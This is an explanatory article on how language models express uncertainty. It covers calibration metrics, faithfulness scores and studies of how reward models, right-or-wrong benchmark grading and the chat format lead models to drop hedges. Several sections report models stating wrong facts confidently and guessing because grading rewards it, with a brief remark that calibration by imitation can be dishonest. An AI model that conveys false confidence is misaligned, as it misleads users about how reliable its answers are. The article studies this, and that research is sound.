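# Training language models to express uncertainty: two-stage methods, uncertainty suppression and uncertainty misalignment

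## How a language model can express uncertainty, and how that is measured

A large language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Its answers to factual questions are fluent and tend to sound equally sure whether they are right or wrong. Research on uncertainty expression tries to change this by training the model to mark doubtful statements as doubtful. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* and found 53 relevant papers, the earliest from 2022.

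A short biography, of the kind a model might write, contains most of the problem:

> Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz was born on 1 July 1646 and died on 14 November 1726. He invented the Leibniz wheel, a part for calculating machines, but I am not sure when.

The birth date is right. The death date is ten years off (Leibniz died in 1716), but the model states it just as plainly. The model gives no date for the wheel and says so in the last clause. That clause is an uncertainty expression, or hedge, which is any wording or number in an answer that signals doubt about a claim.

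*LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a method for teaching models to hedge in long answers, uses Leibniz in one of its own training examples. It splits an answer into atomic claims, each carrying one piece of information, and sorts them into claims that outside sources support, claims that they refute, and claims that the model has hedged. A single verdict on the whole biography would not help a reader who needs to know which date to check.

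If the model usually gets the death date wrong, stating it without a hedge is uncertainty suppression. Hedging on the birth date, which it got right, would be uncertainty misalignment. In most writing on AI safety, "misalignment" means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, but in this literature it concerns only a single claim and the model's knowledge of that claim.

### Words, numbers, refusals and outside estimates

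Hedging words are the most natural way to express uncertainty and the least exact. In studies collected by Ulmer and colleagues, people took "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance, with an average of 42%. They also took it to mean a higher chance when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, even if both conditions were equally common. A hedged answer can also either include the doubtful fact or leave it out. "I think he died in 1726, but I'm not sure" gives the reader a date to check, whereas "I am not sure when he died" is safer but less informative.

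A model can state its confidence as a number instead. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to follow an arithmetic answer with a line such as "Confidence: 61%", or with a word like "medium" that stood for a fixed range of probabilities. Numbers are easier to score than words, but they can suggest more precision than is justified. Listeners treat multiples of five as approximations, according to the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, but a figure such as 52% implies that someone calculated it.

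The model may also decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Refusals and hedges were also rare when the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts in March 2025. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined.

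Hedges, stated numbers and refusals are all part of the text that the model shows the reader. Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence without asking the model about it. One method uses token probabilities. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the answer gives a probability for the whole string. Lin and colleagues point out that this measures uncertainty about wording as well as about fact. For example, "1 July 1646" and "July 1, 1646" make the same claim, so the claim's probability is split between them.

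The other common method looks at agreement among samples. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, put the same question to the model 20 more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the original one:

confidence in a claim = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ answers sampled)

By this measure, the model in the birthday example has no confidence in its first date, since both later attempts contradict it. The estimate is easy to understand but takes a lot of computation, and it changes with the randomness of the sampling. It measures only how stable an answer is.

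These signals can conflict. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note that a model may have well-calibrated token probabilities but badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, so evaluators have to specify which signal they are testing. Users normally see only the text, so the outside estimates matter here mainly as a standard against which researchers judge the text, and sometimes as a training target.

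### The stages of training

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which gives it most of what it can recall. The resulting base model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", and the model outputs George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, other bits of news and web metadata. A base model also makes errors even if its training text contains none. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

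Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training a model on example answers written by people or other models. The model learns to reproduce each example token by token. The loss, the quantity that training is designed to reduce, is high wherever the model gave the example's next token a low probability. It does not compare good answers with bad ones. If the examples contain "I am not sure when", the model learns to write that phrase.

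A reward model supplies that comparison. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes the usual method, in which people choose between two sampled answers to the same prompt and a separate model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. The score then replaces human judgement on answers that nobody has rated.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model being trained writes its own answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more probable. The reward may come from a reward model or, if answers can be checked automatically, from a program. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because a learned reward is only a proxy and the model can learn to score well on it without improving.

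Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as the reference. For each answer, DPO divides the probability under the model being trained by the probability under the reference. The loss compares the two ratios and falls as the preferred answer's ratio grows relative to the rejected answer's. Because only their relative size matters, the loss can fall even while both answers become less probable. A constant controls how far the model may move from the reference.

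DPO and RL also differ in their data. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses RL instead of DPO so that the reward applies to the model's own current answers rather than to a fixed set of preferences. Fixed preference pairs can go out of date as the model changes. This is a particular concern for uncertainty, because where a model should hedge depends on what it gets right.

Here, two-stage training means SFT on answers that contain hedges, followed by DPO or RL to correct where the hedges appear. Yang and colleagues tried it on Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct, open models with seven and eight billion parameters. Most experiments in this area use models of about that size, and their results may not hold for much larger commercial systems.

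### Two standards for expressed confidence

Researchers compare a model's expressed confidence with either its accuracy or its internal confidence. Agreement with accuracy is called factual calibration. If a model is factually calibrated, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Agreement with internal confidence is called faithful calibration. Researchers usually estimate internal confidence from how consistently the model answers the same question when asked repeatedly.

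The 2024 paper by Yona and colleagues turns faithfulness into a score. For each claim a second model, acting as judge, rates decisiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, defined as the probability that a reader would give the claim after seeing only the response. "Barack Obama is an American politician" rates high; "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" rates lower. Then:

faithfulness = 1 − average over claims of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

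Suppose all 20 repeat answers agree on the birth date in the Leibniz biography, but eight contradict the death date. Internal confidence is then 1 for the birth date and 0.6 for the death date. The model stated both dates without hedging, so decisiveness is 1 for each, the gaps are 0 and 0.4, and the two dates together score 0.8. An unneeded hedge on the birth date would also have lowered the score, as the missing hedge on the death date did.

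Now suppose that all 20 repeat answers give 1726, so the model consistently holds a false belief. Its internal confidence in the death date is 1 and its unhedged statement matches that confidence, so the two dates score a perfect 1 by the faithful standard. By the factual standard, the model has made a confident error. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls such cases "honest mistakes" and argues that only more knowledge can remove them. The paper supports the faithful standard partly on grounds of feasibility, since a model can report that it would give the same answer again without detecting whether 1726 is true.

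A model's stated confidence can also be calibrated without reflecting how consistently the model gives an answer. A model might learn that it gets about 40% of questions about minor nobles right, and then attach "40%" to every answer about a minor noble, including those it would repeat 20 times out of 20. The number would be accurate on average but would give no information about the particular answer. Lin and colleagues noted early on that a model could achieve calibration by imitating a well-calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs, which they describe as compatible with a certain kind of dishonesty.

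Which standard matters more depends on the use. Someone deciding whether to rely on a date the model gives needs factual calibration, because a faithful report of a false belief will mislead them. A developer who wants to know whether the hedges reflect anything inside the model needs the faithful standard. That standard also takes more steps to measure, since a judge model has to rate how decisive the wording is and repeated sampling has to estimate the model's confidence. The judge seems to be the sounder of the two. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared one judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, with human ratings of decisiveness and found a correlation of 0.884 on short answers. It is harder to check whether agreement among samples captures a model's "belief", because there is no independent measure of that belief to compare it with.

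A simple average of faithfulness can give a high score to a model that never hedges. Such a model has a decisiveness of 1 on every answer, so its mean faithfulness equals its mean confidence, which is high for a strong model that is sure of most answers. The 2024 paper therefore averages faithfulness within bands of internal confidence and gives each band equal weight. This measure, conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), gives 0.5 both to a model that always sounds certain and to one that hedges at random.

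### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Work on factual calibration often uses three scores. Each requires a confidence between 0 and 1 for every answer and a judgment of whether the answer was correct.

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. The best score is zero. The result depends on the choice of bins, which papers seldom justify.

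The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the model states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest at p = q, so overstating and understating confidence both worsen the expected score.

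AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still have no discrimination. Suppose it answers six of ten questions correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. All ten answers fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the calibration error is zero. A reader can infer from the confidence scores that four answers are wrong but can't tell which, because every correct answer has the same score as every wrong one. These ties make the AUROC 0.5.

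Another model gives the same ten answers but assigns a confidence of 0.9 to six of them, five of which are right, and 0.2 to the other four, one of which is right. It is slightly overconfident at 0.9, where 83% of its answers are right, and slightly underconfident at 0.2, where 25% are right.

| Score | Best value | 0.6 for every answer | 0.9 or 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.24 | 0.162 |
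| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 | 0.79 |

The constant model has the better calibration error, but it is the less useful of the two. The Brier score ranks them correctly because it depends on whether confidence varies with the outcome as well as on whether it is correct on average. AUROC measures only whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, so a model that gave 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one would score a perfect 1 while being badly overconfident. A paper that reports only one of these metrics gives incomplete evidence of how well its model expresses uncertainty.

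An AUROC of 0.79 is typical for factual questions. Yona and colleagues (2026) found that published values cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by declining doubtful questions, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still lost about 28%. This is perhaps the best argument for hedging over refusing, since a hedged answer keeps the information and warns the reader. However, the published values come from models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, and newer models may separate right answers from wrong ones better.

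Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined developers' public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports included dozens of capability and safety benchmarks, but none gave a calibration score.

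## Uncertainty suppression: why training removes expressions of doubt

Uncertainty suppression is a model's failure to voice doubt about claims it is likely to get wrong. It differs from ignorance, which more training text or a search tool might reduce, for example by supplying a date the model cannot recall. A model that knows more has fewer claims to hedge, but it can still state its remaining guesses as facts.

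Further training can help only if the model has some internal signal that separates its less reliable claims from its more reliable ones. Disagreement among repeated answers is one such signal, but it disappears when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Published AUROC values suggest that most models have a usable but imperfect signal on factual questions.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a philosophical essay, describes a model whose answers don't show how confident it is. The model answers 50 trivia questions with an internal confidence of 70% and gets 35 right, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but every answer reads "The answer is X." Someone who sees only the text has no reason to check any of the answers and will accept the 15 wrong ones.

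Researchers have blamed models' lack of hedging on their training text, the people and reward models that rate their answers, benchmarks that mark answers only right or wrong, and the chat format. The evidence for these causes is uneven. Training experiments support the role of reward models, but they used only small models. The case against right-or-wrong grading rests mostly on a mathematical argument.

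### How rarely chat models hedged in 2023

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models that were publicly available in 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and three sizes of LLaMA-2. They asked each model 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, and worded the request in 49 ways, for a total of 125,244 queries. They then searched the answers for strengtheners, which express confidence ("I'm certain"), and weakeners, which express doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe").

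When the prompt contained only the question, about 5% of answers included a phrase of either kind. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the share to 16%, and asking the model to express its certainty raised it to 65%. The models could evidently produce such phrases but seldom did so without being asked.

When the models commented on their own certainty, they expressed confidence more often than doubt. Averaged over every prompt except the plain one, 20% of answers contained a strengthener and 14% a weakener. Six of the nine models used more strengtheners than weakeners. The smallest LLaMA-2 and Claude Instant, a lighter version of Claude, used more weakeners.

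The phrases carried some information about accuracy, but not much. Of the confident answers, those with a strengthener, 47% were wrong, compared with 68% of the doubtful answers, those with a weakener. These are old models on a hard test, so the 47% figure is a poor guide to the error rate of a current system. The experiment is more useful as a record of the pattern that later work tried to explain.

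### Hedging in the training text

A base model learns hedging phrases from its training text, and it might also learn when doubt is warranted. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* by training a 318-million-parameter model from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early twentieth century. The model had no SFT or preference training, so any hedging came from the texts.

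To look for an internal signal, the researchers used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a piece of text. A perplexity of 30 means that the model was, on average, about as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely ones. They wrote three sets of 92 prompts about Chinese history:

- Real events, such as the general Huo Qubing marching out from Longxi, had an average perplexity of 31.3.
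- Invented events, such as an imperial order to conquer the Arab Empire, averaged 74.7.
- Real events with an invented detail averaged 132.8. In one of these, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination and presents the art of flying.

Invented history was therefore 2.39 times as perplexing to the model as real history, and the mixed prompts 4.24 times.

Hedging followed a different pattern. Chen and colleagues sampled 30 to 50 answers to each question and counted expressions such as "have not heard" and "not necessarily". The model used them in 8.3% of its answers to familiar kinds of question and 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. The researchers attribute this to a polite convention in the old texts, in which officials open a detailed and confident reply with "this foolish minister does not know". The model copied this formula when a question resembled a court exchange, but had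 no formula to copy when nothing in the texts resembled the question, so it made something up. For example, given a prompt in which the envoy Zhang Qian returns from India with the art of flight, it continued that the emperor was greatly pleased.

More training did not change this. Over seven snapshots of the training run, the ratio of perplexity on invented history to perplexity on real history rose from 1.21 to 1.50 on a small set of test prompts. Hedging on unfamiliar questions varied between about 2% and 8%, with no upward trend.

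The team also tested base models in English and Japanese. Four sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on web pages, hedged in roughly 4% of answers whether or not the question was familiar. Three Japanese models, trained on Wikipedia and other web text, hedged in at most 0.7% of answers. The largest GPT-2 was the best of the English models at separating real from invented history, yet it completed "The population of Mars is approximately" with a figure of 6.6 billion people. In all three languages, the amount of hedging seems to reflect how often the source text hedges.

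Chen and colleagues call the difference between 8.3% and 3.5% suggestive, because the seven snapshots come from one training run and are not independent. They counted keywords, which is a crude method, and their largest model had 1.56 billion parameters. The English comparison used 30 questions and the Japanese one used 10.

The evidence for an internal signal is limited because perplexity measured how familiar the prompt was, not whether the model's answer was likely to be right. For the English and Japanese models, the researchers also measured perplexity and hedging on different sets of prompts. Familiar wording may account for part of the gap between real and invented history. The phrase about Huo Qubing leaving Longxi occurs 40 times in the Chinese corpus, while the phrase about conquering the Arab Empire never occurs. The two smallest Japanese models did not separate real from invented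 history. The experiments therefore support the claim that base models copy the hedging conventions of their texts better than the claim that these models have an internal signal of uncertainty that their answers don't express.

Chen and colleagues conclude that models need an explicit training signal to say "I don't know" at the right moment, and they name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a model trained on human choices, as a way to provide it. RLHF can do this only if the reward favours well-placed expressions of doubt. Other researchers found that it mostly did not favour them in the models and reward models they examined.

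### Human preferences and reward models

Zhou and colleagues looked for the stage of training at which confident phrasing takes over. They compared three OpenAI models representing successive stages: davinci (base model), text-davinci-002 (SFT) and text-davinci-003 (RLHF). They also compared the LLaMA-2 base models with their chat versions. The models without RLHF used more weakeners than strengtheners, while those with RLHF used more strengtheners. This points to preference training as the cause, but not conclusively, because the OpenAI models were separate releases that may have differed in other ways, and the LLaMA-2 chat models had gone through both SFT and RLHF.

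Next the researchers tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant, a project that built an open chat assistant. They gave it 183 question-and-answer pairs. Each question asked for the capital of a country, and the answers used 30 common phrasings, such as "I think it's".

| Kind of answer | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 |
| With a strengthener | 0.82 |
| With a weakener | −1.86 |

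RL favours whichever answers score higher, so only the differences between scores matter. A model trained on these scores would learn to drop expressions of both confidence and doubt, especially doubt. This fits the behaviour of the chat models, which mostly gave plain statements with neither. However, the result covers only one reward model and one very narrow type of question.

The four sets of comparisons used to train the reward model showed the same tendency, but only faintly. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. When annotators compared a plain text with one containing a weakener, they chose the one with the weakener 9% less often. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the annotators were biased against doubt but did not favor emphatic certainty.

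This finding is weaker than many summaries suggest. DeVilling, for instance, argues that raters reward confident fluency and penalise admissions of ignorance, and that confident fabrication follows from the structure of RLHF. But the essay contains no new data, and the annotators in the study by Zhou and colleagues preferred a plain answer to an emphatic one. The counts are also confounded, because the two texts in a preference pair differ in content as well as tone. Hedged answers are often worse, and in the MMLU test they were wrong 68% of the time. Annotators may have rejected some of the hedged texts because they were wrong or unhelpful.

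Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, removed that confound by comparing copies of the same answer that differed only in stated confidence. They took answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models that pairs a better and a worse answer to each prompt, and appended a line stating a confidence from 0 to 10. The number was between 7 and 10 in one copy and between 0 and 3 in the other. They tested a reward model built on Llama3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, whose probability ratios can serve as a reward. Both consistently rated the high-confidence copy above the low-confidence one, even when the answer was the worse one of its original pair. When the better answer had the low number and the worse answer the high one, the models preferred the worse answer far more often than without the numbers.

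Whether a biased reward model produces a biased chat model depends largely on what the training prompts ask for. Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with several versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm. In ordinary PPO, no prompt asked for a confidence score. In a second version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, so the reward model scored the stated number together with the answer. A third version used the same prompts with a corrected reward model, fine-tuned to score high confidence above low for better answers and the reverse for worse ones.

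The table gives results for Llama3-8B when it answered without reasoning first. SciQ covers science, CommonsenseQA covers everyday reasoning, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. Each cell shows ECE, then AUROC.

| Training | SciQ | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.093 / 0.61 | 0.208 / 0.59 | 0.461 / 0.55 |
| PPO, no confidence scores in training | 0.068 / 0.65 | 0.173 / 0.58 | 0.425 / 0.54 |
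| PPO with confidence scores | 0.096 / 0.50 | 0.222 / 0.51 | 0.548 / 0.52 |
| PPO with confidence scores and corrected reward model | 0.027 / 0.61 | 0.121 / 0.56 | 0.399 / 0.58 |

Once the reward could depend on the stated numbers, AUROC fell close to 0.5 on all three datasets, meaning the model's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Replacing only the reward model sharply reduced calibration error and restored some of the lost AUROC. Because the prompts and the algorithm stayed the same, this is the most direct evidence that a reward model's bias can produce overconfident statements.

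The correction worked less well on Mistral-7B. Again without prior reasoning, calibration error on SciQ fell from 0.112 to 0.011, but AUROC also fell, from 0.54 to 0.51. Removing the reward's bias against doubt brought the model's average confidence closer to its average accuracy, but did not improve how well its confidence separated good answers from bad ones.

Leng and colleagues' results for ordinary PPO are harder to reconcile with the common claim that RLHF ruins calibration. For Llama3-8B, calibration error was lower after PPO in nine of 12 comparisons, across six datasets and two ways of prompting. Leng and colleagues still summarise PPO's effect as a loss of calibration, and they show that models state mostly high confidence after preference training.

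Rising accuracy can explain at least some of this. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning rose from 55% to 74%, while its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If a model is overconfident at every level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, the model was almost completely certain both before PPO, with an average confidence of about 0.985, and after it, at 0.996. The error shrank because more of its answers were right.

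These experiments used models of seven and eight billion parameters and scored numbers that the prompt had requested. Hedges that a model volunteers in ordinary prose are a different behaviour, and Zhou and colleagues remain the main source on how reward models score them. The two sets of results are consistent with each other, but nobody has yet traced the effect from annotators to reward model to missing hedges within one training run of a large commercial model.

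### Right-or-wrong grading

A different explanation starts from the way developers score their models. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of giving the right year for Leibniz's death, and a benchmark awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. The expected scores are:

guess: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

"I don't know": 0

Guessing scores better than abstaining, even if the chance of being right is 1%. Kalai and colleagues state the general result that abstaining is never the best response under such marking, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. They imagine one model that signals its uncertainty correctly and never makes things up, and another that differs only in always guessing when unsure. The second model will rank higher on an accuracy leaderboard.

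A penalty for errors changes the sum. Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions for each question name a confidence threshold t, and that a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points while "I don't know" still earns zero. With a threshold of 50%, an error costs one point:

guess: 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4

Now the model should say that it doesn't know. With a threshold of 25%, an error costs a third of a point, and the guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × ⅓, or about 0.07. It pays again, because 30% is above the threshold. For any chance q of being right, the expected score of a guess is

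q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. Some examinations for people have used similar penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

The proposal depends on telling the model the threshold. The best policy is then the same at every threshold: answer whenever confidence exceeds it. If the threshold is hidden, a model that often abstains will score higher under some penalties and a model that rarely abstains will score higher under others, so developers have no agreed target.

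Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine marked answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades each answer from 1 to 10. Judging by the grading instructions, an admission of ignorance may score below a fair answer that contains invented details.

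The arithmetic is correct, but it compares only a guess with a refusal. A hedged guess, such as "I think he died in 1726, but I'm not sure", still contains an answer, and a grader that looks only for the year would give it the same mark as a plain one. Kalai and colleagues write that binary evaluations give no credit for expressing uncertainty. This is true in the sense that a hedge earns nothing extra, but it does not mean that a hedge lowers the score. Right-or-wrong grading therefore gives models a strong reason to stop refusing but only a weak reason to stop hedging. The low reward for weakeners explains the loss of hedges more directly.

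The argument also assumes that developers choose training methods and model versions by benchmark scores, since a benchmark only ranks finished models. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure it. The link between scoring and training is more direct when developers use RL on questions that a program can check. If the program gives a reward of one for a right answer and zero for everything else, the sum above is the training objective, and a model that guesses will receive more reward than one that abstains. Experiments that change this reward test the idea better than a survey of benchmarks does.

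Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, called its argument "entirely theoretical" in a talk published by FAR.AI, a research organisation. The paper does reprint a chart from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the version after RL was less so. Because the chart compares only the model before and after RL, it is equally consistent with harm to calibration from grading and from biased reward models.

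More recent figures show that guessing is not inevitable. In OpenAI's post about the paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the time, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time. The comparison shows that a developer can release a model that abstains on about half of a difficult test, even while most leaderboards reward guessing. It doesn't show that a change in grading caused the difference, because the two models differ in many respects.

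### The chat format

People usually use language models through a chat template, a fixed layout that marks which words come from the user and which from the model. Researchers had found poor calibration in chat models but had tested them only with the template, so the template might have been responsible. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the template's effect from the model's. They tested six open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and measured calibration on MMLU from the probabilities each model gave to the four answer options.

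The base models had an average calibration error of 0.06. After instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, the average was 0.19 without the chat template and 0.22 with it. Most of the increase in calibration error therefore came from the training, not the template. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points after tuning and by another 1.1 with the template.

In each of the three families, calibration error rose at most about half as much in the larger model as in the smaller one. For Llama 3.1, it rose from 0.07 to 0.17 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.06 to 0.11 in the 70-billion-parameter one. Three families are too few to establish a trend, but much of the research on suppression uses models at the small end of this range, and its results may overstate the problem in larger systems.

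The chat format had a larger effect when the researchers asked the models how confident they were that a proposed answer to a question was correct. The answer appeared either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. The researchers measured confidence in three ways: from the probability of the word "true", as a percentage, and as a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high".

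Confidence was higher on average when the answer appeared in the model's own turn. The gap was 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases. It varied widely between models. For phrases, it was under 3 points for the larger Llama 3.1 and 46 points for the larger Qwen3.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias". They suggest that a model treats its own answer as probably correct because it would otherwise have given a different one. They also point out that sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect and raised confidence in the user's answers.

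In the main experiment, though, "own" means only that the answer appeared in the model's turn. The researchers put each of the four options there in turn, so three of every four were wrong and many were ones the model would not have chosen. The answer's place in the conversation raised confidence, regardless of who had produced it. The gap also appeared on open-ended questions, where it averaged between 8 and 20 points depending on the dataset and the way of asking.

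Moving the answer into the user's message also improved calibration, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend it as a remedy that needs no training. If the same model gives a better estimate under a different framing, then the ordinary chat format is hiding a signal, as suppression requires. The main experiment cannot quite establish this, because the change of framing may mainly make the models less sure of everything. Only a quarter of the proposed answers were right, so any general drop in confidence would have improved the score, and the models had plenty of room for one. Their confidence in the four options for one question should have added up to 100%, but the total averaged between 198% and 315% in the model's turn, depending on how they were asked, and between 135% and 243% in the user's. The researchers also saw no clear separation between the confidence given to right answers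 and to wrong ones.

All of these tests asked for a confidence estimate and none counted the hedges that a model adds unprompted, so they bear only indirectly on suppression. For GPT-5.2, a recent commercial system, confidence in answers placed in the model's own turn was 8 points higher when measured by the probability of "true", 11 points higher as a percentage and 22 points higher on the scale of phrases.

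Comparable evidence on frontier models is scarce. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 documented how RLHF affected calibration, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that later releases did not include this information. Outside researchers can compare base and trained versions of open models such as Llama and Qwen, but not of commercial systems whose developers keep the base model private.

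## Uncertainty misalignment: doubt that does not match what the model knows

Uncertainty misalignment, a term from the LoGU paper by Yang and colleagues, is expressed doubt that does not match what the model knows. A model can hedge often and still mislead readers if it hedges on the claims it gets right.

The mismatch can take three forms, which the Leibniz biography can illustrate. First, the model might write "I am not sure when he was born" even though it gives 1 July 1646 whenever it is asked, so the reader misses a correct date. Second, it might hedge only the birth date and then state a wrong death date plainly. The unhedged death date is also a case of suppression, but the remedy is different because this model already hedges and needs to move the hedge to the death date. Third, the model might write "His early life is unclear", which could refer to his birth date, his parents or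 his schooling and is so broad that it can hardly be wrong. A more useful hedge, such as "I do not know his birth date", names one fact that the reader can look up.

Yang and colleagues count only specific doubt as accurate. When they prompted small Mistral and Llama models to hedge, many of the doubts were vague, such as "I have no detailed information about Annabel's early life." Such a hedge also prevents few errors, because the model can give a wrong birth date in the next sentence without contradicting itself.

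Researchers have no agreed way to determine what a model knows, which they must do before they can call a hedge misplaced.

### What it means for a model to know a fact

*Defining Knowledge* (2024) argues that researchers have used the word "knowledge" loosely for language models. Many have followed a 2019 definition under which a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". But models often complete two equivalent sentences differently. The paper also asks whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. The tests used in research on hedging avoid this question about related facts by covering one fact at a time.

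Models also know some facts more reliably than others. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted facts into four grades according to how reliably a model produced them. They tested the base version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on each question with ten prompts that differed only in their four worked examples of similar questions.

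For each prompt, they collected one answer at temperature 0 and 16 at temperature 0.5. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At 0 it always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it picks less probable ones more often.

| Grade | How the model answers | Example from the paper | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Right with every prompt at temperature 0 | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
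| MaybeKnown | Right with some prompts at temperature 0 | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Right only in some of the random samples | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The share of facts in each grade depends heavily on the model and the questions. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) applied the same grades with 20 prompts and found that 46.6% of facts were HighlyKnown and that WeaklyKnown was the smallest group. In both cases, a substantial share of facts lay between the extremes. A test that returns only "known" or "unknown" must set a cutoff among these facts, and a different cutoff would reclassify some good hedges as bad.

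### Three tests and some hard cases

In the LoGU paper, Yang and colleagues turned each hedged claim into a short question, such as "When was the company founded?", and asked the model. If the model answered incorrectly, they counted the hedge as justified.

In *UNCLE*, a later benchmark by much of the same team, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked the model the short question five times at temperature 1. They classed the fact as known if at least one answer was right, and as unknown otherwise.

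The remaining test is agreement among samples, which needs no answer key and gives a degree of confidence rather than a yes-or-no result. It belongs to the faithful standard, while the other two tests belong to the factual one.

Each test can go wrong, but on different cases:

| Test | False belief held consistently | Lucky guess | Fact recalled only under some wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short question | Unknown | Known, if the one guess happens to be right | Depends on the wording used |
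| Five samples, none correct | Unknown | Often known | Depends on the wording used |
| Agreement among samples | High confidence | Low confidence, if the guesses vary | Can be high under either wording |

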